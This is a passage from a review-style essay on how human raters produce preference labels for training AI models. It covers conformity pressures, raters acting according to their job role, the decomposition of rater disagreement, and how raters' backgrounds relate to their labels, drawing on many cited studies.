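Most raters of AI outputs never see a tally of earlier votes, but they may still learn what other people expect through the way companies check and pay for their work. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. All ten held research roles in North America, so their accounts may not describe the large AI companies. The study documented several sources of pressure but did not measure their effect on labels.

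Some teams include check questions whose answers they have decided in advance, and compare each rater's labels with those answers. Four of the ten interviewees had done this. The comparison catches careless work when a question has a correct answer. But if the question is whether a joke is offensive, a rater who fails has a reason to learn the team's view and apply it to later jokes. The rater would then be conforming to the people who wrote the answers, though this effect on other labels is inferred from the incentive.

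Raters are under more direct pressure to agree with each other when their pay depends on it. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of many raters and refused to pay them. They object that this is unfair to workers and does not fix the labels if the items are ambiguous. Seven interviewees calculated inter-rater agreement, and several said they felt they had to reach high agreement for others to accept their data, even though they knew this does not make labels correct.

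Such pay could distort labels. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B, and a company pays a rater only for matching another rater picked at random. If the others answer honestly, someone who prefers B gets paid 70% of the time for marking A and 30% of the time for marking B. If everyone who prefers B marks A to earn more, every label favours A and the minority's preference is missing from the data. Honest labels would have given A a lead of 0.85 in log-odds, but with unanimous labels the lead grows as large as the training procedure allows.

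This example assumes that raters can guess what the others will choose. In an online experiment that Franzen and Mader review, 391 crowd workers saw the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and the amount they earned for a correct answer varied. Paying for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often. This is related evidence but not a direct test, because the workers could see the popular answer and earned money for being right, not for agreeing. The effect of agreement-based pay on raters who see no one else's labels is therefore an inference, and some payment schemes are designed to remove the incentive.

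In calibration meetings, raters discuss examples to align their standards. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) provide related evidence in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, a study of 58 people's opinions on a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. However, a political discussion among strangers is very different from a calibration meeting, and participants may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than pressured to conform. Raters who change their labels after a meeting may likewise have understood the guidelines better. If discussion contributed to the near-perfect agreement on Setswana tweets labelled within a minute of each other, it may also have done so for reasons other than conformity.

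Adjudication, the step in which a team settles on a final label for each item, can remove disagreement from a dataset without changing any rater's mind. Three interviewees needed a single label for items they believed were genuinely ambiguous. If one person decides after seeing how the others voted, that person is in much the same position as Eickhoff's workers, so the bandwagon effect probably applies. It is less certain whether adjudication also makes the original raters conform. It could do so only if they learn that they were overruled, and even then the effect is inferred.

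Workers could also spread expectations through forums by telling each other which answers a company accepts. Harvey and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a system that lets crowd workers share experiences, organise and help one another. It is a guess, based on the existence of such forums, that workers use them this way and that it changes their labels.

### Two Estonian raters who came to agree

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, report a result that looks like conformity. Three raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts on a slider from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 for one rater and 0.42 for the other).

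This is surprising under the usual model, which treats each score as a stable opinion plus independent random error. Under that model, the correlation between two raters cannot exceed the geometric mean of their correlations with themselves, which here is 0.49. The raters may have influenced each other between the rounds.

Gailit and colleagues do not report that the two raters met, received feedback or saw each other's scores. They told the raters that the purpose was to see how scores might differ after four months, but did not tell them that most of the texts had been disputed. They interviewed the raters only after the second round. Both said they recognised some texts but did not remember their earlier scores.

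The choice of texts explains much of the result, through regression to the mean. Gailit and colleagues selected 220 of the 250 because one rater's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Suppose two raters would normally score a text around 70, but one of them was distracted and gave it 10. That slip makes the text more likely to enter the second round, where both raters score it around 70. They now agree, and the rater who was distracted disagrees with their own earlier score.

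The correlations fit this explanation fairly well. On the 250 selected texts, the three raters' first scores were almost unrelated or slightly opposed, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.15. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two raters' first scores correlated at 0.63. Their second-round correlation of 0.68 is therefore close to their normal level of agreement, and most of the apparent improvement comes from starting with texts on which the raters had disagreed.

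A fourth rater's scores suggest that selection is not the whole explanation. This rater later scored all 1,000 texts and agreed with the first three about as well as they had agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.68. On the 250 selected texts, though, the fourth rater's scores correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two raters' new scores. If the new scores had changed only because the two raters did not repeat their earlier mistakes, the fourth rater should have agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

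The two raters may have settled on a similar way of reading difficult texts. One of them described looking at the adjectives first and then at the text's purpose, and scoring a text as more subjective if it was trying to sell something. If both did this, their scores would agree without either knowing the other's. The two raters also saw the disputed texts in one batch, while the fourth rater saw them spread among all 1,000, and this may have affected the scores. An unreported conversation between the two could also explain the agreement. To narrow down the explanations, researchers could ask the two raters to rescore a random sample of texts without contact, and give new raters the 250 disputed texts as a single batch.

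## Rating as a social role and a job

Raters who never meet can still give matching labels if they have learned the same idea of what the job requires. Such a rater chooses the reply they think someone in their position would choose, rather than the one they want. If raters work this way, a preference label reflects how they understand the task and may reflect little of their own preferences.

### The logic of appropriateness

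The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen described two ways people decide. Under the logic of appropriateness, people work out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then do what such a person does there. Under the logic of consequences, which the usual model of rating assumes, they choose the option whose outcome they value most.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a computational model. In their model, a person has a store of memories, a workspace that holds whatever is relevant at the moment, and a prediction network that works like a language model. The network continues the pattern in the workspace, and the continuation is the person's action:

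chance of an action = p(action | what the person sees, what the person recalls)

Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will probably eat the apple. If she also recalls that a friend asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A belief that apples are forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also affect her choices in many other situations.

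The formula has no term for utility. Alice's liking for apples is one more item in the workspace, alongside the friend's request. Leibo and colleagues suppose only that people's choices can be modelled as if they reasoned through their situation and identity before each act, not that they actually do so.

### How a role could produce one label

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a politician. Reply A is funny and cruel, and reply B is milder and less funny. At home, the rater would laugh at A and choose it.

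At work, the pair reminds the rater of other things, such as the guidelines page on demeaning humour and a check question the rater failed last week after choosing a similar joke. With these memories in the workspace, the rater sees the task as reviewing a company's product rather than finding a good joke. The rater's enjoyment of satire now matters less than their role as a reviewer on this project. Reviewers on this project choose the milder joke, so the rater marks B.

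Suppose raters in this role choose A over B 10% of the time but would choose it 70% of the time at home. A reward model trained on their work labels would score B above A by 2.2 in log-odds, while one trained on labels that reflect their own taste would score A above B by 0.85. A developer can't tell from the labels whether the raters chose according to their own taste or their role.

After a few hundred similar pairs, the rater may mark B at once without recalling the guidelines. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation. A rule that a person has retrieved often enough becomes part of the prediction network and affects later choices without coming to mind.

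### Neither conformity nor habit

A role can guide people even when nobody is watching and they don't know how anyone else answered. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Martha, a guest who helps herself to food from her host's refrigerator but doesn't read the host's diary, although she is unlikely to be caught.

The line between a practice and conformity is still not sharp. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through its customary approval and disapproval, so even Martha's restraint depends on how people generally react to those who read others' diaries. Researchers could tell the two apart in raters by credibly announcing that nobody will check a certain batch. Raters who had only been trying to pass the checks should then drift toward their own taste, while those who had adopted the standard should keep applying it.

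Habit is also hard to separate from a practice, because people usually act appropriately without thinking. But a practice has standards that a person can misunderstand, whereas a rater who always clicks the left-hand reply out of habit has not misunderstood anything. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe a reviewer at a labelling company in Buenos Aires who was sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it. The reviewer concluded "I had been wrong all along", rather than that the client had different tastes. This makes sense only if the reviewer had been trying to meet a standard someone else had set.

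### Who decides what a label means

Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at this company and at another in Sofia, both of which label images for other firms. Their 24 interviews also included managers elsewhere and engineers who use such data. They found that raters usually took their doubts up the hierarchy instead of settling them with one another. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the rater to a reviewer, a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects.

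In one project, the Buenos Aires team had to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The team members tried to guess which categories the client would value instead of relying on their own judgment. Miceli and colleagues sum up their reasoning as "what would the client want?" rather than what the data contained. This is very close to the logic of appropriateness. But the team was also competing for a contract, so guessing the client's wishes made commercial sense whatever the raters thought of their role. The clearest statement of this reasoning came from a quality analyst, whose job included finding things the client would pay for.

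In Sofia, raters sorted faces in photographs by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories that the client had chosen. The researchers expected this to be difficult, but the raters found the answers obvious. The rater who managed the project recalled no questions from the others. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories that people come to see as natural.

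The explanation is plausible, but people also find a label obvious when it matches what they see. Many of the raters in Sofia spoke limited English, and the researchers acknowledge that some oversimplified their answers. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly because they expected power to be easier to trace there. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how such companies organise the work than of how raters think. It also concerns images, not preferences between replies.

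### Which role a preference rater has

The wording of a question can suggest a role to the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. In the extension model, raters stand in for the developers and try to answer as the developers would. In the evidence model, raters report what they know about the facts or about their community's views. In the authority model, the raters' own decision counts because they represent the public.

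A rater could answer differently in each role without changing their mind about the joke. The rater might choose B when asked which reply fits company policy, say no when asked whether most people would find A offensive, and say yes when asked whether the chatbot should be able to produce A. If a developer stored all three answers as judgments of "harmlessness", the rater would look inconsistent.

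Companies often push raters toward extension. Check questions do this when the developers supply the correct answers. Tying pay to agreement can also do it, as can the way companies select raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta tested data workers on how well they understood its guidelines and how closely they matched its quality criteria and its rules on sensitive topics. The people tested wrote example answers, and Meta has not disclosed whether preference raters took the tests too.

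Leibo and colleagues compare raters in this position to a jury, which applies the rules as the court explains them, rather than to voters, who express their own wishes. Other studies ask for the rater's own wishes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* put participants in the position of users by asking which answer they would prefer to receive, and its instructions did not treat more personalised answers as better.

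There is little direct evidence of how paid preference raters understand their role. Nine of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had both labelled data and managed labelling projects. Someone who helps write the definitions is in a different position from a contractor who receives them from a distant company. However, Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. One would expect this if raters were trying to work out what the job requires, and it would give them a shared bias.

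### What examples in the instructions teach

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how closely crowd workers copied the examples in their instructions when writing questions for 14 datasets used to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one wording pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias.

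A match between the examples and the workers' questions is, on its own, weak evidence that the examples influenced the workers, because some of the patterns are common in English. In one dataset, only one of the seven examples began with "What" and a verb such as "is" or "did", yet about 40% of the workers' questions did. The workers probably did not need an example to write questions that way. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, which tend to match each dataset's own instructions.

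Their small experiment is more convincing. Ten graduate students wrote questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with or without the examples. For questions about the duration of events, 68% used "how long" with the examples and 38% without. For questions about who or what a passage refers to, the shares asking for a name were 32% and 8%. With only ten participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the examples clearly seem to have narrowed what people wrote.

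The students may have followed the examples because they took them as a guide to what the researchers wanted, which would fit the idea of a role, or because the examples were the first thing that came to mind, which would be anchoring. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by telling participants that the examples show only one kind of question and that other kinds are equally welcome. People who were trying to meet the researchers' standard would then vary their questions, while anchored people would keep producing the same kind.

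Choosing between two replies leaves less room for imitation than writing questions does, but rating guidelines often include sample verdicts that raters can imitate. If the winning reply in every sample uses bullet points, raters may conclude that the company wants bullet points, even if nobody there intended this.

### The rater's state as a possible influence

Working conditions could also affect labels, even if the instructions and the role stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under prolonged psychological strain judge replies differently, but this is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from preference raters. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. It could carry over if the same people also rate replies, or arise in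 preference work itself when prompts concern suicide or abuse.

Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry rule but lets utilities depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A over B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A in state s − u_B in state s)))

observed rate = average of P(A over B in state s) over the states in which raters worked

In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain reply. This raises the reply's observed rate by 3 points. If the two replies are otherwise evenly matched, the rate goes from 50% to 53%, and a reward model scores the favored reply 0.12 higher than the other. The shift is a shared bias, although it does not require raters to influence one another.

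Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and are slow to move on to advice. Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters, namely that this preference grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that companies do not publish.

The other predictions concern trained models. One is that the emotional style will be strong in replies about trauma or loneliness and weak in replies to neutral questions. A company that deliberately trained its model to be warm toward distressed users would produce the same pattern, so a model's replies alone could not establish that strained raters were the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design among the alternative explanations.

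Researchers with access to the labels could check whether they change during a session or over months. If the labels stayed stable after adjusting for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, that would weaken the hypothesis. A change would support it but not prove it, because raters also learn and get bored. A more conclusive test would be an experiment that randomly assigns raters to review distressing or neutral material in the morning, then has everyone judge the same pairs of replies in the afternoon. Researchers would need to obtain informed consent and provide support, since the experiment would expose people to the strain it studies.

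### Feedback as a judgment about a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF in practice trains models to meet the standards of a role, even though developers describe it as learning human preferences. Developers usually ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, or whether it follows the user's instructions. Raters therefore judge how good the reply is as an assistant's work, not how good it is for them or overall, and they prefer one reply to another because it better meets that standard.

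They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having one, but the same people could judge, after considering the law and the interests of writers, that a chatbot should not do this. Adding up users' answers about what they would enjoy would not reveal what they think a chatbot should do.

The argument is persuasive about what developers ask for, but less persuasive about what they receive. Raters asked about helpfulness may instead answer according to their own taste or react to alarming words, as some raters of the nuclear reactor prompts may have done. The argument also does not cover every kind of feedback, since a user who presses the thumbs-up button may just be pleased.

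Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for a narrow task in which people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against length in math homework help. They object mainly to treating the score as a measure of what people want in general. They also argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards for AI systems. This claim about who should have a say does not follow merely from the fact that raters apply standards.

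### Could a norm be one more term in the utility?

A defender of the usual model can accept all of this and add the norm to the formula:

log-odds of choosing A = (taste for A − taste for B) + w × (fit of A with the norm − fit of B with the norm)

In the two-joke example, raters' taste gives A a lead of 0.85. If the norm subtracts 3.04 from that lead, A trails by about 2.2, and raters choose it 10% of the time. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply has one utility made up of two parts. As long as the instructions stay the same, a reward model could fit these labels as well as any others.

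Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that utilities can depend on norms but consider this only a partial solution, because the combined number doesn't show which norms influenced the rater or whether they should have. This objection is about what developers should train on. It doesn't show that the formula predicts raters' choices badly.

Leibo and colleagues concede that reward-based theories can account for the same facts as their own theory. They prefer theirs because it doesn't require anyone to specify a reward function and because it explains where tastes come from. For example, people may like a kind of music because they grew up listening to it, but a theory that starts from fixed utilities has to assume that preference without explaining it.

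The claim of simplicity is hard to accept for rating, because this account needs a prediction network comparable to a language model, while the Bradley–Terry model needs one number per reply. The point about the origin of tastes is more relevant, because a rater who spends months rewarding a certain tone may come to like it. Even answers to a question about the rater's own taste would then partly reflect the effects of the job.

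The reply in terms of utility also becomes untestable if the defender may choose a new norm term for every role and every set of instructions, because the formula can then fit any result after the fact. To make a prediction, the defender has to hold something fixed, such as each rater's taste and the size of the norm's effect.

### When the instructions or the role change

Suppose three groups of raters differ in taste and, without a rule, choose the crueller joke 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The developer then introduces the rule against demeaning humour. If the rule shifts everyone's log-odds of choosing that joke by the same amount, differences in taste will still show in the labels. If raters instead set their taste aside and apply the rule as the role requires, the groups' labels will be alike, apart from some mistakes. The table assumes that the middle group ends up at 10% in both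 cases.

| Choice of A by taste alone | Choice of A if the rule is an added term | Choice of A if the role replaces taste |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |

Researchers could run this test by first asking raters which joke in each pair they enjoy, then giving them the rule and a new set of similar pairs. Leibo and colleagues' theory is compatible with either result, because its prediction network can combine several influences or let one prevail, so the test would distinguish only simple versions of the two accounts. A developer could still learn from it how much raters' taste affects their ratings despite the instructions.

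Changing the raters' role would also test whether the norm term belongs to the replies or to the role. Suppose the developer asks the same raters to ignore company policy and choose as ordinary users. If the term belongs to the replies, raters should keep choosing B, the milder joke, because it is as inoffensive as before. If it belongs to the role, they should return to A at once, and switch back to B when they resume the policy work. Raters acting from habit would also keep choosing B at first, but this would fade with practice.

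The defender can explain an immediate switch by attaching the norm term to the role. Both accounts then agree on what matters for training, which is that a reply's utility can change with the rater's role. Suppose half the labels come from policy reviewers who choose A 10% of the time, and half from the same people acting as users, who choose it 70% of the time. The combined rate is 40%, so a reward model that receives no information about the role scores B 0.4 above A. That understates the preference for B under the policy and reverses the users' preference for A.

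## What disagreement between raters shows

Labels can look like ordinary disagreement when people rate in different roles or keep changing their minds. Suppose raters A and B score the same reply from 0 to 100, then score it again a month later. If both have firm opinions, A might give it 80 both times and B 20 both times. If neither does, A might give it 80 and then 20, while B gives it 20 and then 80.

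In both cases, a dataset with one score per rater contains one score of 80 and one of 20, which average 50.

### Splitting a score into parts

In both cases, all four scores are 30 points from the mean of 50, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 900. The cases differ in the source of that variance. With firm opinions, all of it comes from the gap between A and B. With swapped scores, both raters average 50, so all of it comes from each person's change between rounds.

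When several raters score several replies more than once, researchers can divide each score into more parts:

score = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion + remainder

| Part | A's scores for two replies | B's scores for the same replies | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 | Both think the first reply is better |
| Rater | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 | A scores everything higher |
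| Rater-by-item | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | A and B have opposite preferences |

If everyone scored lower in the second round, that would be an occasion effect. The remainder covers changes with no common direction, such as A and B swapping scores.

If rater A scored only one reply, nobody could tell whether A likes it or scores everything generously. Even with many replies, generosity is hard to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives high scores may like the items more or may use the scale differently, so it counts only the rater-by-item part as personal taste. Generosity cancels out when a rater compares two replies, but a standard reward model gives each reply a single score, so it learns the item part and averages out differences in taste.

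### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Two correlations give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in ratings comes from shared opinion, personal taste and instability. The correlation between one rater's earlier and later scores reflects both shared opinion and personal taste, while the correlation between two different raters reflects only shared opinion. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant faces looked had a correlation of 0.62 with the same person's earlier ratings and 0.37 with other people's. That makes the variance roughly 37% shared opinion, 25% personal taste and 38% instability. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves about 8% for personal taste.

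How much ratings reflect shared opinion or personal taste also depends on the question and the response format. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that shared opinion outweighed personal taste for directly visible traits such as masculinity, while the reverse was true for trustworthiness. Yes-or-no questions increased the contribution of shared opinion.

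*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* attributes about one seventh of the variation in answers on US political issues to ideology, three sevenths to other stable individual preferences and three sevenths to instability. Answers were much more stable among people who knew more about politics. This is less instability than Converse described, since more than half of the variation reflects lasting opinions.

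Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran a similar test on labels for text. From each of four tasks, they chose 50 items on which earlier raters had often disagreed. Sixteen crowd workers labelled the items, then labelled them again two weeks later. Workers matched each other's labels 66.7% of the time and repeated their own 74.2% of the time.

Two workers disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and a worker disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. If a worker's two labels were independent apart from that worker's lasting leanings, about three quarters of the disagreement between workers (25.8 divided by 33.3) came from inconsistency within each person, and the rest came from stable differences between people. The estimate is rough because the study had few workers and selected disputed items, and some of the inconsistency may have been inattention.

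By the same calculation, the stable share was about 34% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, even though researchers usually treat that task as objective. It was only about 19% for judging offensiveness.

Repeat labels can show that a disagreement is unstable, but an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues gives no support for using them to find out why. They had reasoned that if raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably a matter of opinion, and that if raters also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their final classifications had no clear relationship with either agreement between raters or raters' agreement with themselves.

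Researchers seldom ask raters to label the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a collection of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported test–retest reliability, which is very few even though many of the other papers had no labels to repeat. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Fifteen did not make clear how long raters waited before labelling items again, and most of the others had raters repeat items in the same session, when they might have remembered their answers. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed about labelling projects seemed not to have heard of collecting repeat labels.

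### Ten reasons to disagree about a reply

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two datasets to study why people disagree about chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of replies. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

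The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten sources. A disagreement can have several sources, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
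| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' mistakes, and that developers are wrong to treat them as noise. This explanation is plausible. One prompt, for example, asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two replies interpret the request in different but reasonable ways, one by describing such a server in the first person and the other by displaying a command prompt.

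The amount of disagreement between raters does not by itself rule out random mistakes as the cause. Suppose four raters all prefer the same reply in every pair, but each independently marks the other reply by mistake 10% of the time. At least one rater would then disagree with the others on 34% of pairs, close to the 39% in MultiPref. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when raters have strong preferences in opposite directions, as they did in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

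The list of sources is also weaker evidence about what caused the disagreements than it looks. The researchers agreed reasonably well on how to classify the pairs (kappa of almost 0.6), but they inferred the raters' reasons from the replies. Nearly any two replies differ in length, so a difference in length does not prove that the raters disagreed because of it. A rater who chose the shorter reply might also choose the longer one next week, and only a repeat judgment would reveal this.

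Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small gap between a reward model's scores for two replies should indicate that raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the gap identified pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every rater's label did not help.

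The researchers then trained models to predict how much opinions of a reply would vary, as well as its average score. These models identified divisive pairs somewhat better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted individual choices about as well as the earlier ones. So the text of the replies partly indicates where people will split, and they don't split only where the replies are equally good. But even the better models predicted only about two thirds of individual choices, so their scores allow only a rough test of this.

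AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed about. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore penalise a model for its answer to a question on which people disagree.

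### The same replies in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether disagreement depends on the items or on how people rate them. They had 33 graduate students rate 720 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset, using two formats. In one, students scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two replies and said how much better the preferred one was. Each pair had the same two raters in both formats.

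Neither comparing replies nor scoring them one at a time produced clearly better agreement between students. Two students comparing replies made the same choice 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). When the researchers inferred choices from the single scores, two students agreed 54% of the time (kappa 0.38). Students' direct choices matched the choices implied by their own scores only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), so they were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other.

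The two formats also produced disagreement on different items. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 means that the items were the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends mostly on the format.

Chance could produce this result without any effect of format. Suppose 40% of the items are contentious, and two raters disagree strongly a quarter of the time on a contentious item, in either format. About 10% of items would then count as ambiguous in each format, close to the 10% and 13% the researchers found. Only a quarter of those items would also count as ambiguous in the other format, an overlap of 0.25. To find out whether format matters, the researchers would have needed students to repeat the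 task in the same format.

The study shows that students did not have fixed scores in mind that both formats would have recorded. The format may have affected their answers, as in the preference reversals in gambling experiments, or the difference may reflect the instability that Abercrombie and colleagues measured.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also examined the role of the rater, by comparing people with language models. Pairs of models agreed much more than people did, with kappas of 0.75 or higher. The items the models disagreed on were almost entirely different from those that were ambiguous for people, with an overlap below 0.07. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The tested models' higher agreement may also reflect shared biases rather than better labels.

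### Who the rater is

If disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, their backgrounds and beliefs should predict some of it, and there is good evidence that they do. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, conservative raters and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to the summary in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023). In their own study of 109 crowd workers, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how workers labelled hateful tweets about women.

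However, these effects explain only a small part of the variation. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten sets of ratings on questions such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' recorded traits, which always included demographics and sometimes attitudes or behaviour, explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance. In the data from Sap and colleagues, the figure was 4.5%. By comparison, such traits explained about 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

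Part of the reason is that much of the variance comes from the texts, since some are plainly more toxic than others. In the data from Sap and colleagues, differences between texts accounted for about 57% of the variance, and raters' traits explained about a tenth of the rest. Across the ten sets, that share ranged from 1% to 15%.

Demographics explain little of the variance in ratings even when the pool of raters is broad. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which used a sample that matched the United States population in age, sex and race, demographics accounted for 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study with raters from 50 countries in which individuals differed more than countries did.

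The percentages may still understate the importance of identity. Hu and Collier's model estimates whether a group gives higher or lower ratings on average, and assumes the difference is the same for every text. But the raters in Sap and colleagues' study who were more lenient about one kind of language were harsher about another, and those effects partly cancel in an average. In the terms of the variance formula, the model includes identity's contribution to the rater part but not to the rater-by-item part.

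The texts and the raters' traits left between 25% and 70% of the variance unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest this remainder could reflect unmeasured beliefs and experiences. It could equally reflect instability in each rater's answers, and it is impossible to tell which from one label per person.

Researchers can use two datasets, DICES and PRISM, to look for differences in how groups of people rate chatbots. In DICES, many people from different backgrounds judge the safety of the same conversations, so researchers can compare groups on identical items. PRISM also includes information about its participants, but they mostly scored replies in their own conversations, so a group that gave lower scores may be stricter or may have asked harder questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some PRISM participants scored an identical reply differently on two occasions.

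### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022) argues in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* that researchers should keep differing labels instead of reducing them to one. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right, whereas a text may have several reasonable labels. If six of ten raters call one joke funny and all ten call another funny, a majority vote labels both jokes funny. A developer who keeps only that label can't tell that many users won't find the first joke funny. Plank argues that this loss affects every stage of development, including how developers judge whether a model is right.

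The argument assumes that raters usually give their best judgment and that mistakes are a separate matter. Professionals also disagree, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a kappa of only 0.46 between expert content moderators.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides more support. Raters judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose a single label 83% of the time, so the paper attributes much of the variation to differences between people who were each fairly clear about their answer. Labels also varied on items that earlier raters had labelled unanimously. But a rater who is clear about an answer may later change it. On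 the same kind of task, the workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed 27% of their labels within two weeks.

Two raters can also give different answers while holding the same view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater would accept from the one answer the rater has to choose. If two people both find a reply acceptable as either "helpful" or "neutral" and each picks one at random, they will disagree half the time. Letting them select every answer they accept would show that they agree.

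*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, and it interprets this switching as indecision. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed. Some disagreement therefore probably comes from people who found the choice hard, rather than from people with opposing tastes.

Researchers could also ask raters for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and treats differing labels with valid reasons as genuine variation. This makes sense in principle, but it depends on raters knowing why they chose a label, and Wu's choice blindness experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

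### Agreement on a wrong answer

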